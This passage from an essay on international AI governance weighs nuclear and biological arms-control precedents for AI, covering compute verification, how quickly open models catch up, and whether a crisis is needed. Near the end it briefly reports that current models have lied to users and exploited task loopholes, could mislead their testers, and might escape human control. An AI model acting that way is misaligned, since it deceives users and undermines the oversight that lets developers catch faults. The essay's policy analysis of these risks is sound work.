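The last three methods need little new technology, but the other three can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Simpler physical checks could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), think governments could jointly monitor the gates and fences of data centres within two years, because most sites already have cameras and guards. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on similar monitoring of missile factories under START.

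Large data centres would pose the same problem as large reprocessing plants. At the speed assumed above, a site with 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations a year. A 1% error in its accounts could hide about 30 training runs at the upper limit. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the work continuously as well as check the totals.

Even perfect accounts would show only the size of a training run, not what the model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with an inspection problem under the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement would convince experts everywhere that an AI model is safe.

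### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most serious difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers it consists of, can make as many copies as they like. According to Hatz's summary, Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, admit that this has no direct nuclear parallel. They also note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

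Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. The company heads too make decisions that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through people who misused the model.

Private ownership does not rule out inspection, since nuclear and chemical inspectors already visit commercial plants. Governments can also control private developers. Accascina reports that in 2026 the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline, and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. Other countries had no say in either decision.

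AI is also hard to limit because the same model can plan a school timetable and search for flaws in a power company's software. A limit on size will catch useful models along with dangerous ones, so a treaty would have to offer countries something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. This arrangement could divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, as many countries already complain the NPT does.

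The two leading countries, the United States and China, currently have little interest in binding rules. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its weights and training methods. Baker and colleagues hope that inspectors can learn what they need without seeing such secrets, but much of the equipment for this does not exist yet.

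Critics of the comparison add that governments disagree about AI's risks, while Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear bomb could do. But that shared understanding was not enough to produce an agreement on nuclear weapons in 1946, though one might still help with AI. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that assessments led by scientists can build trust between rival countries.

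LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. Domestic rules have come faster than international ones, and applying them would train the officials and produce the records that an international agency would need. How much domestic rules could achieve alone depends on how quickly developers in other countries catch up.

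### How much time would control of the frontier buy?

Supporters of compute controls reply that copying matters less if governments step in before a model is trained. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and run in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. In an earlier study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that verification for AI could become manageable if countries focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

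That reply is convincing about training the largest models, but those models don't stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, an AI research group, found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If governments halted only the companies with the best closed models, and developers of open models continued at the same pace, the open models would catch up in about four months, and nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

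The actual delay might be longer, because developers of open models learn from the leaders and could slow down without them. A particular dangerous skill might also spread faster or more slowly than general ability. Open models need large training runs too, so Epoch AI's finding counts mainly against compute controls that cover only a few companies, rather than compute controls in general.

| What governments stop | What ends the advantage | Rough delay |
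|---|---|---|
| Leading closed models | Open models catch up | 4 months, from Epoch AI's finding |
| American frontier models | The nearest Chinese company catches up | 6 months, according to Scher and colleagues |
| American and Chinese frontier models | The next country catches up | A couple of years, according to Scher and colleagues |
| All runs above 10²⁴ calculations | Better methods make smaller runs as powerful | About 4 years for a model that takes 10²⁶ today |

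The last row uses an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). After about 8.4 years it would need only 10²², and its developers would no longer need permission.

A breakthrough could shorten these periods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research on training methods too. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough to monitor. Such a ban would be even harder to verify than a limit on chips, because researchers need a data centre only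 to test ideas at scale.

Four months is too short to negotiate a treaty, but a company could use that time to give the people who maintain important software early access to a new model. They could then repair flaws before attackers had an open model of similar ability.

### What the biological record adds

A single hidden copy of a trained model is enough to replace all the others, which is true of a germ but not of plutonium. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed how little the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, could do about such a danger.

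A ban on advanced AI that relied on promises would face stronger temptations than the ban on biological weapons did. The United States gave up biological weapons that its commanders had little use for, but AI is attracting heavy investment. Wilkinson and colleagues cite forecasts of $98 billion in Chinese AI investment for 2025 and report that private investment in the United States had reached $110 billion.

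In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control and finds AI harder to govern in all eight respects he considers, including verification. He makes a good case about the commercial and military rewards but is less convincing on verification. Inspectors would find a frontier training project easier to identify than a germ weapons plant, because thousands of ordinary sites can grow bacteria, while far fewer buildings can house and power the thousands of expensive chips that frontier AI requires.

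Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, through which countries share information about military AI. Such measures are easier to agree on than limits, but the voluntary reports under the Biological Weapons Convention are a poor precedent.

Professional restraint worked better for gene splicing and mirror bacteria than it has for AI, partly because no industry depended on either yet and some of the people calling for restraint would have done the work themselves. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it, but the leading companies kept developing more capable models. An AI researcher who refuses to work on such models can also expect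 a competitor to hire someone else to do it.

Identity checks on people who buy or rent compute would resemble the screening of DNA orders. They would share its main weakness, that a rejected customer can try another supplier. But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could make the checks a condition of supply.

### The conditions for correction, applied to AI

The cases of ozone, gene splicing and air safety suggested eight conditions that help societies correct mistakes. AI meets some of them only for certain models or in certain places.

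| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is visible early | Disputed | People noticed the 2026 break-ins, though one took 55 days, but a model might conceal a more serious fault |
| Harm is traceable to its source | Yes for closed models, often not for open ones | Companies can search records of their own systems, but not of copies that others run |
| Society can survive the first mistakes | Disputed | It has survived every incident so far, but experts disagree about more powerful systems |
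| Few people can cause the harm | Yes at the frontier, no after an open release | Few can train the largest models, but anyone can download an open one |
| Substitutes exist | Disputed | Narrower systems can do many jobs, but perhaps not those that companies and armies value most |
| Critics are protected | Outside companies, but doubtful inside | Academics can speak freely, while employees risk their careers |
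| Rules can be revised | Yes in the EU, not internationally | The Commission can change its compute threshold, but no binding international limit exists |
| Breaches cost something | On paper in the EU, not internationally | The Commission can impose fines but had not yet done so for the 2026 break-ins |

Much of the wider argument depends on whether society can survive the first mistakes. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted attacks, mass unemployment and wars, but not losing control to a system much more capable than people. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

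These opinions are about systems nobody has built, so they cannot settle the dispute. If the pessimists are right, trial and error will fail for this mistake, however well it works for others. If they are wrong, a decades-long halt would give up medical and economic benefits to prevent a danger that ordinary regulation could have handled.

The dangers of AI may not be visible early, partly because models can mislead the people who test them. Scher and colleagues cite cases in which current models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks, against their developers' intentions. The developers found these cases, which is encouraging, but a more capable model might be harder to catch.

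Protection for critics would be among the easiest conditions to improve. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready, but cite a report that a leading AI company had suppressed whistleblowers. Inspectors who rely on employees to report hidden training runs will learn little if those employees expect to be fired or sued.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become possible only when the consequences of inaction have become too serious to ignore. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international agreement on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new body to monitor the financial system. In both cases experts had long understood the risks, but governments acted only after a disaster.

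The claim is too strong if it means that only a crisis or disaster can lead to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis and without a new one. The gene-splicing rules and the EU's AI Act also came before any disaster. But those rules and the Act did not require rival powers to trust each other, and the convention had no inspections. Binding, verified limits on a technology that rivals badly want have been much rarer.

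The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of the theory. Inquiries and voluntary agreements followed, but no binding international limit did. The break-ins may have been too minor or, as Thomas Birkland's research on disasters would suggest, governments may have had no acceptable proposal ready.

Waiting for a larger crisis is a flawed policy because the first one might be beyond repair. If one possible crisis in ten were, waiting would fail one time in ten, even if every other crisis led immediately to perfect rules. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes control harder. Chips spread, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control everyone who can run it.

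However, Baker and colleagues suggest that a near miss or a frightening experiment could persuade rivals to cooperate without a catastrophe, as the Cuban missile crisis did. This gives companies another reason to report incidents openly.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree which risks are unacceptable, give AI safety institutes emergency powers and prepare ways to shut down a model. Chatham House suggests leaving disputes over enforcement and sovereignty until after governments approve a treaty. That would make drafting easier, but governments could get stuck on the postponed disputes, as they have with the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

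Preparing verification equipment is more urgent than drafting treaty language, because diplomats can write a text in weeks if they have to. Even the simplest monitoring of data centres could take up to two years to set up, enough for six doublings at the four-month rate. If governments start only after a crisis, they may have to either wait for the equipment or sign another ban that nobody can check.
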